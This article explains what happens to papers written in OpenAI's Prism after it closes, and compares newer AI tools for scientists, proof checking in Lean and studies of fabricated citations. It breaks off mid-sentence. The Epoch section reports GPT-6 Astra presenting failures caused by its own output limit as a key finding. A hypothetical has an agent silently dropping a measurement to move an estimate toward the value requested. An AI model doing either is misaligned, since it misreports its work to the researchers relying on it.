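Judging by the order of events, OpenAI most likely wanted one general agent instead of a separate AI product for each kind of work. The Next Web reported a plan to extend Codex to office tasks beyond coding, and then to bring ChatGPT and Atlas into the same app. After March, Codex was already doing much of the AI work in Prism. The rest of Prism was a LaTeX editor, with shared editing, compile servers and a system for saving people's work. OpenAI would have had to maintain all this for one file format while competing with Overleaf, which had been doing it for more than a decade and said that fewer than 5% of its active users paid.

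OpenAI hasn't confirmed this inference. Weil's departure may also have mattered, because he had found Crixet and brought it into the company. But he announced his exit as the reorganization became public, so it's unclear whether Prism lost its main supporter because of the new strategy or was easier to close because he had left.

### Getting a paper out of Prism

To export a project, the author clicks its name and chooses Export, and Prism downloads a ZIP file after a few seconds. OpenAI's help page warns that the file doesn't include comments. If a co-author has left a question in the margin, someone should copy it into the LaTeX source after a percent sign, which tells the compiler to ignore the rest of the line:

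```latex
% Ana asks: did we allow for the delay in stopping the watch?
```

The ZIP file contains only the current version of the project, so an author who may need an older draft should restore that version and export it too. It's also sensible to compile the exported copy elsewhere before 1 January, while the original is still available for comparison.

One of OpenAI's instructions can make an exported paper fail to compile. OpenAI told Prism users to give an image's location relative to the file that loads it. If a thesis had a chapter in `chapters/results.tex` and a plot in the main folder, the chapter file had to load the plot as `../drops.pdf`, where `..` means "one folder up". But an ordinary LaTeX compiler run in the main folder starts from that folder even for images in a chapter, so it would look for the plot outside the project and report that the file was missing. Deleting `../`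 fixes this, and an agent is well suited to making that change in a thesis with fifty figures.

Authors can upload the ZIP file to Overleaf and keep working in a browser. On Overleaf's free plan, a group would have to keep its paper within the 10-second compile limit and have no more than two authors on the project. In its migration guide, OpenAI directs people to Codex instead, which is a much bigger change to how they work.

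### A coding agent on a folder of LaTeX files

To work this way, the author needs a LaTeX installation such as TeX Live, a coding agent and preferably Git. The first steps could look like this on a Mac or Linux computer:

```sh
unzip falling-bodies.zip -d falling-bodies
cd falling-bodies
git init
git add .
git commit -m "Copy exported from Prism"
latexmk -pdf main.tex
codex
```

The first two lines unpack the project and open its folder. The three Git commands save a version to return to if something goes wrong. The next line compiles the paper, and the last starts Codex. Someone who prefers Anthropic's agent would type `claude` instead.

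The author then describes the task in ordinary language, for example: "Fix the undefined references and any table that is too wide. Don't change the wording, the numbers or the equations." The agent goes through the same loop as it did in Prism, but uses the compiler on the author's computer. When it has finished, the command `git diff --word-diff` shows what changed, word by word:

```text
compares measured times with Equation [-\ref{eq:fal}.-]{+\ref{eq:fall}.+}
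```

The square brackets mark the deleted text and the braces mark its replacement. This is harder to read than Prism's red and green, though many code editors can show the same changes in color. If the author dislikes the result, `git restore .` returns the paper's existing files to the saved version.

The table compares this arrangement with Prism after the March upgrade.

| | Prism | A coding agent on a local folder |
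|---|---|---|
| Setup | A browser and a personal ChatGPT account | A LaTeX installation, an agent and preferably Git |
| Working with co-authors | Everyone edits one shared copy | Each person edits a copy and merges the changes |
| Comments | Beside the text | In the source, or in another program |
| Preview | Beside the source | Usually a separate PDF reader |
| LaTeX packages | Many common ones | Any that the author can install |
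| Data and code | Files uploaded to the project | Any files the agent has permission to use |
| Choice of model | OpenAI's | Depends on the agent |
| If the company ends the product | OpenAI deletes the project | The files stay on the author's computer |

People whose papers depend on code gain the most. A physicist may have a simulation, 40 gigabytes of results and a paper about them on the same machine. An agent on that machine can rerun the simulation with a corrected constant, redraw the figures, and then find every sentence that quotes an old number. In Prism, the physicist would have had to upload the data or keep that part of the work outside Prism.

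But keeping the paper on one's own computer doesn't keep it private. The model normally runs on the company's servers, so the agent sends OpenAI or Anthropic whatever it reads. The agent may also be able to read more than the paper. It is safer to start it in the paper's folder and think before giving it access to anything else.

Codex can also cost more than Prism did. OpenAI limits how much Codex use each plan includes, and in September it introduced a $500-a-month plan with the largest allowance it offers to individuals, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Fixing a few references uses very little of any plan's allowance, but running agents on a thesis and its data every day uses much more.

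### What co-authors and beginners lose

The Linux user on OpenAI's forum could easily get Codex to edit LaTeX files but missed Prism's live view of the finished page. They had heard that this view would come to the Codex desktop app, but the app wasn't available for Linux, which many people in scientific computing use.

An experienced user can build a substitute. The command `latexmk -pvc` recompiles the paper whenever a file changes, and many PDF readers then show the new version automatically. Prism's users didn't need to know this, and someone who has only written in a browser now has to install several programs and learn some commands before asking for an edit. An agent can help with much of the installation, but a beginner may not be able to tell whether it has done so safely.

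Live co-authoring is harder to replace. Suppose Ana asks an agent to shorten the introduction, and Ben corrects two sentences in it while the agent is working. In Prism, Ana and Ben would have been editing the same copy and could have seen each other's changes. With Git, Ben's corrections and the agent's shorter version are in separate copies that someone has to combine.

Writing each sentence on its own line makes this easier. LaTeX treats a single line break as a space, so the PDF looks the same. Git can then merge two people's corrections to different sentences if there is an unchanged line between them. Telling the agent not to rearrange the lines also helps, because otherwise Git may show every paragraph as changed. Neither step helps if the agent has deleted a sentence that Ben has just improved.

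Overleaf's Git link is probably better for most groups, because only the author who runs the agent has to install anything, learn Git or merge the agent's work.

OpenAI has since released some of the missing features separately. On 29 September it introduced Codex Cloud, which runs coding tasks on OpenAI's machines and lets people start them from a browser or phone. An author could probably use it for a paper by setting up an environment with LaTeX installed. Each task runs in an isolated workspace, though, so co-authors still wouldn't be editing a shared copy.

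The same day, OpenAI introduced Pages, documents that several people can edit together, with comments and help from ChatGPT. Pages is available to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and OpenAI doesn't list LaTeX among its features. Until the end of December, a group can use Prism to write together in LaTeX with an agent in the same window, without paying or installing anything. OpenAI has not announced another product that offers all of this.

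## Claude Science and OpenAI's later tools for scientists

Anthropic launched Claude Science on 30 June 2026, and OpenAI launched Rosalind Workbench on 28 August. Both are products for scientists in which an agent works mainly on a laboratory's data, usually in biology. Any writing comes afterwards, and neither product is an editor for papers.

Anthropic's reasoning was close to OpenAI's in January. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) also says that researchers have to move between too many programs. But none of its examples is a program for writing papers: they are PubMed (a search engine for medical papers), Jupyter (a notebook for code), R (a language for statistics), and a terminal for a computing cluster.

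### What Claude Science runs on

Claude Science is an app that uses the same Claude models as the rest of the customer's plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*. A lab installs it where its data already are, whether that is a laptop, a Linux machine, a rented machine in the cloud or the login node of a cluster (the computer through which researchers send jobs to the others). Researchers open it in a browser.

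Suppose a lab has measured which genes are active in each of a million cells, and the results fill much of its cluster's storage. The agent can write the analysis script, ask permission to use the cluster, submit the job, check whether it failed and collect the results. It keeps the data in memory, so it can answer a second question without reloading everything.

The raw data stay on the lab's machines, but as with other agents, the company receives whatever the model reads. That could include the first ten rows of a patient table, if the agent prints them to find out what the columns mean. A hospital would need to decide whether this is acceptable before installing the app.

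Claude Science can query more than 60 scientific databases. They include UniProt for proteins, PDB for the three-dimensional structures of molecules, ClinVar for genetic variants and disease, and ChEMBL for the effects of drug-like compounds. The agent handles each database's own format and query language. The app also uses software from the chipmaker NVIDIA to connect to specialized AI models, including Evo 2, which works on DNA, and OpenFold3, which predicts molecular structures. Labs can add their own tools and save an analysis as a "skill" that the agent can reuse.

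A coding agent such as Claude Code could already run scripts and submit jobs, so part of what Claude Science offers is convenient packaging. Manifold Bio, which designs drugs that travel to a particular organ, told Anthropic that the difference was judgment, because Claude Science could gather the right data and rank targets for an experiment from start to finish, using what the company had learned from earlier programs. This is a customer's comment in a launch announcement, though it does describe a specific task.

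### Tracing a figure to its code

When Claude Science makes a figure, it saves the code, the software environment, a plain-language description and the conversation that led to the figure. Although the app comes set up for biology, it can run ordinary Python, so the author of the paper on falling bodies could use it to estimate *g*. Suppose the agent gets 9.16 from the two stones, and the author asks for something closer to 9.81. The agent could get part of the way there by changing one line of the script:

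```python
height, time = np.loadtxt("drops.csv", delimiter=",", unpack=True, max_rows=1)
```

The setting `max_rows=1` makes the script read only the first stone, and the estimate rises to 9.25. A co-author who sees only the number in the finished paper can't tell that a measurement is missing. With the saved record, the co-author can find the changed line and the request that led to it.

The record of the environment is useful because the same script can give different results with different package versions. Rerunning saved code also doesn't query the model again, so the answer shouldn't change between runs, unlike the lists Seah got from Prism's literature search.

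A second agent reviews the work for incorrect citations, numbers it can't trace and figures that don't match their code. It might well miss the discarded stone, because the figure matches its code, so someone still has to check whether the code does the right thing.

Anthropic's most convincing example came from Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies how inherited genetic variants affect the risk of glioma, a kind of brain tumor. Francis reported finishing analyses in roughly a tenth of the usual time. Francis's group also validated the results independently, but Anthropic's announcement has no details of that check. Companies also choose their most satisfied users for a launch.

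### Rosalind Workbench

OpenAI's product, Rosalind Workbench, is only for the life sciences and has its own model, GPT-Rosalind, built for biology and chemistry. *No. 024*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, describes the Workbench as an environment inside ChatGPT with molecular viewers, tools for aligning genetic sequences and a record of where each result came from (Torres, 2026).

The most developed workflow in OpenAI's *Rosalind* is for sequencing data. A researcher imports DNA sequencer files and sample details, checks the inputs and approves a plan for the analysis. The agent runs it, and the researcher reviews measures of data quality before choosing the next question. Other workflows compare possible drug targets, examine how a variant might change a protein, or plan a follow-up experiment.

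OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind's performance per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) improved by between 4.42% and 53.7% on four tests of life science work. A model can improve on this measure by giving equally good answers in fewer tokens, so the percentages don't show how often a biologist can rely on the answers.

Rosalind Workbench is a research preview that researchers can download or open in Codex. OpenAI restricts direct access to the GPT‑Rosalind model more tightly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), the model came out of preview on 11 September for eligible organizations in a trusted-access program, with published prices from 5 October.

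OpenAI suggests Codex as a replacement for Prism, and Codex is also one of the two ways to use the company's biology product. This fits the idea that OpenAI wanted one general agent with added tools for particular fields.

Google released Co-Scientist, its tool for generating hypotheses, in August, according to Torres. It helps at an earlier stage, when a researcher is deciding what to test and may not have data to analyze.

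### What happened to the manuscript

Researchers can draft a manuscript in Claude Science beside the analysis, mark a passage to ask for a change, and preview text in LaTeX or Markdown, a simpler format. But Anthropic doesn't list journal templates or simultaneous editing among its features. *The Claude Science product guide* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends the app for analysis, figures and results, and other Claude products, including one for Microsoft 365, for documents. The guide does list drafting a methods section as a use for Claude Science, which is sensible because the saved code already shows what the researchers did to the data.

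Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Claude Science to write long review articles. Some agents read thousands of papers and store each paper's central claim and main numerical result. Other agents use the stored results to write the sections and draw figures, and each writing agent has a reviewer that checks its accuracy and citations. A review like this could previously take Lecoq's team up to two years. The team now has about ten, many of them over 100 pages long.

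These reviews show how much text the system can produce, but the quality of that text is not yet clear. Lecoq's team was still working with specialists to improve the reviewing agents when Anthropic described the project. A human specialist could need weeks to check a 100-page review properly.

OpenAI's description of Rosalind Workbench doesn't mention manuscripts or LaTeX. On its general page for scientists, OpenAI lists drafting manuscripts and managing citations last, with grant applications and presentations, as part of the "work surrounding science". In January, OpenAI had wanted to bring a scientist's tools together in the manuscript.

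The table compares the three products.

| | Prism | Claude Science | Rosalind Workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts from | A LaTeX manuscript | Data and code | Biological data and published evidence |
| Main fields | Those that use LaTeX | Life sciences | Life sciences |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's servers | The lab's computers, with the model at Anthropic | A download, or inside Codex |
| Record of past work | Earlier versions of the paper | Code, environment, description and conversation for each result | A record of each result's origin |
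| Writing | A full LaTeX editor | Drafts, with LaTeX and Markdown previews | Not a listed feature |
| Several people editing at once | Yes | Not a listed feature | Not a listed feature |
| Access | Free with a personal ChatGPT account | Paid Claude plans, with some free academic seats | Research preview |

The likely users are different too. The newer products may be very useful to a biologist who writes in Word and so had little reason to open Prism, but neither offers much to a mathematician who liked Prism for writing with co-authors.

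### Free access for academics

Claude Science is still in beta. It runs on macOS, Windows and Linux and is available to people with a Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise plan. Company employees can use it if an administrator turns it on, whereas Prism never opened to business accounts. On 27 August Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted one-year seats for scientists. Standard seats are free and premium ones cost $15 a month, according to Torres. To qualify, researchers must work at an academic or nonprofit institution, which Anthropic checks through the head of the research group.

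OpenAI's program, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, is much larger. It began as a pilot on 29 July with a plan to reach 100,000 people. The first wave drew more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, and OpenAI decided to fill the first 10,000 by lottery, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026).

On 16 November OpenAI raised the target to 200,000. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* describes a new round of 50,000 grants, awarded first come, first served, with applications opening on 23 November. Each grant gives ChatGPT Plus to one researcher and up to two collaborators, so the round could cover 150,000 people. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train its models on data shared through the program, a clearer statement than it gave Prism's users.

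The grants don't replace what Prism offered groups. Five coauthors would need two grants, and they would get separate ChatGPT accounts rather than a shared manuscript.

### OpenAI's study of its own users

OpenAI studied how scientists in the pilot work with AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed messages from 1,819 participants in fields from biology to mathematics. Only 251 scientists answered survey questions. Shan and Chatterji are affiliated with OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there.

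The participants sent 580,186 scientific messages between 20 August and 22 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). That is about 66 per person each week, ten times the rate among the 1.3 million people in OpenAI's January figures. The comparison is rough because the January count included only graduate-level messages, but these scientists were clearly heavy users.

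An automated tool sorted the messages by research activity. OpenAI's researchers saw only the labels, as 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026) explains. This protected unpublished work, but nobody could read a sample to check the labels.

The table separates what OpenAI counted from what scientists estimated.

| Finding | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average scientist's messages that concerned reading and learning | 27.7% | Messages |
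| Average scientist's messages that concerned writing and communication | 26.9% | Messages |
| Requests for a whole research project without human involvement | 0.4% | Messages |
| Requests that scientists followed with a request to clarify, check or revise | 31.8% | Messages |
| Scientists who used ChatGPT to develop research ideas | 68% | Messages |
| Scientists who said they spent time checking or correcting answers | About 45% | Survey |
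| Time the same work would take without AI | 1.9 times as long | Survey |
| Scientists who expected AI to bring an important discovery sooner | 97.6% | Survey |

More than a quarter of the average scientist's messages were about writing, while OpenAI was preparing to close its editor for papers. Scientists evidently want help with writing, but they can get much of it from an ordinary chat, and the study doesn't show how many would want a special editor.

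The 68% figure includes anyone who sent at least three messages about research ideas in the period. Scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in about 36% of these messages, gave it a specific problem in about 35%, and asked it to propose the research question in only 23%. Liao and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the suggestions ended up in a paper.

The follow-up rate is a poor measure of how carefully scientists check answers. It counts only the next scientific message sent in the same conversation within seven days. A scientist who opens a cited paper and finds that it doesn't support the claim may never tell ChatGPT, while someone who asks for a simpler explanation counts as following up without having checked anything.

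The productivity estimate relies on participants' own judgment, and METR found that programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville also said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). The participants had all applied for more access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI.

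The figure of 1.9 is also an average over eight kinds of work. Scientists thought their coding would take nearly three times as long without AI. If a biologist spends half the week on experiments that AI doesn't speed up, and the other half's work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, the whole week's work would take only 1.45 times as long.

Google's own survey produced a more modest estimate. According to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours, the same work would take about 47 hours without AI, or 1.2 times as long. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need for more checking. Demirer and colleagues found a similar backlog in software, where the extra code piled up before the later stages.

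The forecast about discoveries is the least informative of OpenAI's numbers. Scientists imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and estimated how much sooner it would come with AI. Someone who expected to save only a few months could count toward the 97.6%. The more useful figures are the 72% who expected to save at least three years and the 21.6% who expected to save seven or more. These are still expectations about an imaginary project, so they don't show that AI has brought any discovery forward.

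A company is better placed than an outsider to count what its users do. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions, also has this advantage. But these companies can't learn from their logs about scientists who tried their products once and gave up.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested what models could do without help. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

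Epoch graded each result against the requirements it would set for an employee. The score is the share of those requirements that the model met, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Suppose a chart needs correct data, readable labels and a clear message. If the model meets only the first two requirements, it scores 67%, but Epoch still can't publish the chart.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the October test, each averaging 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Fable 5.1 still produced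 a cluttered graphic after being given many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made a serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though the limit had caused them.

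A saved record like Claude Science's would have helped a person find this mistake, because the limit was in the setup. A reviewing agent that only compared the numbers with the code could have missed it, since the runs had failed.

Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

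No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test is also small and covers the work of one organization that does desk research on AI, so it doesn't show how a model would do with a biologist's sequencing data.

Epoch's results are compatible with large time savings for scientists. If an analysis takes a scientist six hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes two, the scientist saves four hours even if Epoch would have graded the AI's version as a failure. But a mistake like the low text limit can take much longer to find, so a scientist who checks for only two hours may miss it.

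## Whether papers can be checked as code is

The main objection to OpenAI's comparison between science and software is that a paper can't be tested by running it. Programmers can find many mistakes without reading the code, because they can run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Compiling a LaTeX paper only typesets it, so a paper with false claims can still compile without errors.

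### A passage with two mistakes

Suppose someone adds air resistance to the paper on falling bodies. This invented passage contains two deliberate mistakes:

```latex
A stone of mass $m$ falls at speed $v$. The air resists it with a
force $kv^2$, as Galileo established \cite{galileo1638}, so
\begin{equation} \label{eq:fall-air}
  m \frac{dv}{dt} = mg + kv^2.
\end{equation}
```

The equation compiles without a warning, but its plus sign should be a minus because air resistance acts against the fall. With the correct sign, the stone speeds up until air resistance balances gravity, then falls at a constant speed of *v* = √(*mg*/*k*). As written, the equation has the air pushing the stone downward with increasing force, so a stone that should level off at 40 meters per second would reach infinite speed after about 6.4 seconds.

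The mistake in the citation is harder to spot because *Two New Sciences* is a real book, its entry in `refs.bib` is correct, and the book discusses air resistance. But the rule that resistance grows with the square of the speed came later, from Christiaan Huygens and Isaac Newton.

A programmer's methods work on the sign. Someone can copy the equation into code and write a test for it:

```python
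def acceleration(v, g=9.81, m=1.0, k=0.006):
    return (m * g + k * v**2) / m   # copied from the paper

def test_air_slows_the_stone():
    assert acceleration(10) < 9.81
```

The test fails because the function returns 10.41. But a paper has no such test until someone writes one, and that person has to know that air slows a falling stone. The test also checks only the code, so if the simulation had the right sign and the author mistyped it in the paper, the simulation would pass and the paper would still be wrong.

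Software tests can miss errors too, but the problem is milder because people who use a program often notice when it goes wrong. Readers of a paper may never try out its equations.

### What a program can check

A program can look up every reference in a database and flag those it can't find. According to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues checked papers from two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, for a few cents per paper. Roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers had at least two references that were probably fabricated.

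Such a check makes mistakes, because a real work missing from the databases looks the same as an invented one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references. After checking them by hand, its authors were confident that 30 were fabricated.

The citation of Galileo would pass, since the book exists. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper about an AI system for small research groups, points out in its discussion of earlier work that whether a source supports a claim is a separate question. A language model with access to the text can help by finding the relevant page. But its answer is an opinion, and the author still has to decide whether, for example, a result in mice supports a claim about people.

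A co-author or journal can also rerun a paper's code to see whether it produces the same numbers. *Instrument Effects* calls this recomputation and distinguishes it from replication, which requires new runs and new data. If whoever timed the stones in the falling-bodies paper always stopped the watch late, the script would still return 9.16 every time. Only someone who dropped the stones again with a better timer would find the problem. Recomputation would also miss the problem in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, in which the code ran but an output limit had ruined the results.

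Programs can also check much of a paper's algebra, but they can't determine whether the result matters. A language model may produce a useful assessment of the result's importance, but no test will show if that assessment is wrong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the strongest counterexample to all this. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, an author can state a theorem and have a proof checker verify every step of the proof. Here is a very small example:

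```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : 2 ∣ a) (hb : 2 ∣ b) : 2 ∣ a + b :=
  Nat.dvd_add ha hb
```

The first line is the claim that if 2 divides *a* and *b*, it also divides their sum. The second line is the proof, which applies a theorem already in Lean's library. If the author changed `a + b` to `a + b + 1`, Lean would reject the proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean.

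Nobody could have read that much code in a day, but mathematicians confirmed the proof by the next afternoon. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
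3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they were identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Much of the checking in Sutherland's (2026) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* resembled software testing. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, and one independent checker checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

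The first check depends on people. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³), but it still compiles.

Lean would reject any proof of that statement, so this slip would be noticed. A statement weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because the proof can be valid while the paper still claims too much. When OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, according to Xena, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

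The same release contained an error of the kind a proof checker can prevent. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI withdrew them because a wrong sign broke an argument in one and the other two relied on a related construction, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

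Lean wouldn't necessarily catch the wrong sign in the paper on falling bodies. The equation is a claim about how stones fall through air, and a Lean proof would have to assume it. If the equation had the plus sign, Lean could verify a valid proof that the stone reaches infinite speed. Machine-checked proof therefore covers the deductions in a scientific paper, but not the measurements or the choice of equation.

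Formal proof checking is spreading quickly in mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Some Lean experts want to proceed more carefully. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large coordinated effort but warns that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

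### What the proof leaves to people

Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. They can now drop the assumption without understanding Alpöge's proof, much as a programmer can use a library without reading its code. But they also want to know why the hypothesis is true, partly because the proof's method may solve other problems.

Rubinstein (2026) has begun writing *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* with Claude, Codex and Gemini to try to understand and explain what a computer had already checked. The process still includes a LaTeX paper, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The draft derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it fully proves, and lists what remains to be written.

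OpenAI now treats its own mathematics in a similar way. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

### Output and quality

Most papers have no equivalent of a Lean proof, so reviewers have to judge them by reading. When Prism launched, critics worried that AI would give reviewers far more to read. Gizmodo wrote that journals had been "flooded with papers of dubious quality" since ChatGPT appeared, and recalled that a biology journal had published an AI-generated picture of a rat with impossible anatomy.

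The article also cited *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science).

To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and recorded which words it favored. They looked for the same pattern in later abstracts and counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract that showed the pattern. They then compared the change in that author's output with the change among similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

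AI users' output rose 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gain was 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is consistent with AI saving the most time for people who write in a second language.

The figures may overstate the effect. An author who posts more papers has more chances to set off the detector, so a busy period could look like a result of using AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

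As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, followed the same pattern.

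The study found that sophisticated prose used to be a weak sign of good research and is now a misleading one in papers written with AI's help. Gizmodo concluded that people still produce better research on their own, but the study doesn't show that. Researchers with thin results may rely more on AI to make them sound impressive, which would produce the same pattern even if AI made no one's research worse.

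However, after authors began using AI, they were about 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer, so they weren't simply citing the same famous papers as everyone else.

### Fabricated references

Some of the works AI suggests don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references in three databases. Such searches miss some real works, so the researchers took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes another large count, published by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*.

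| Study | Papers examined | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million preprints and journal papers, 2020 to August 2025 | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046, in 2,810 papers |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers, up to April 2026 | 30, in 14 papers |

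The two large studies differ on how common fabricated references are. Topaz and colleagues found about 3 per 100,000 over the whole period, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about 270 per 100,000 in biomedical journals by August 2025. The later date explains only some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the methods, since Topaz and colleagues counted references they identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from a change in the failure rate. That rate could also rise for other reasons, such as authors citing more obscure works.

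According to the studies, the problem is growing. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and in one of every 277 in early 2026. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came from small numbers of unmatched references spread across many otherwise ordinary papers, not from a few fraudulent ones. These papers came more often from small teams and from authors with few earlier publications. Peer review seldom removed the references. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85% of the fabricated references remained in the journal versions. The researchers also estimated that 79% of such references get past arXiv's moderators, who aren't responsible for checking reference lists.

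References are the easiest part of a paper to check the way programmers check code. A journal could probably remove most invented references with little effort by running a database search on every submission and asking authors about any references the search didn't find, but it would still publish the citation of Galileo.

### Edits that change the meaning

Models sometimes change the meaning of text they proofread, though proofreading seems safer than asking for references because the author has already written the text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The models' revisions changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions had. The researchers still found worrying shifts when they asked the models to correct only the grammar.

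One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means the opposite. It also removed the word "perhaps" from the student's conclusion that America wasn't ready for these cars. Removing a word like that from a scientific paper could present a possible cause as an established one.

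The study has some weaknesses. The researchers measured meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that another AI model assigns to a text, and a large change in the numbers may not matter to a reader. The models were told to fix only the grammar, but they also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which included suggestions about its content. And the three models were small and cheap, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

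In one experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had AI write much of the essay were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than those who wrote without it. The participants chose how much to use the AI, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Torres reported the figure, as "nearly 70%", for grammar edits, which were tested in a different experiment.

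A diff would show these changes, but only to an author who reads every line of it.

### More papers than reviewers can read

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years, and its public list for the 2027 edition shows 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to ICLR, the machine learning conference, also grew, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

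STOC's program committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, each member would read about 50 papers, although outside reviewers share the work.

Besides low quality, the committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding it, and that researchers who do so may be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. Better AI could therefore make papers more accurate and still leave reviewers with too many.

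STOC adopted five rules as an experiment:

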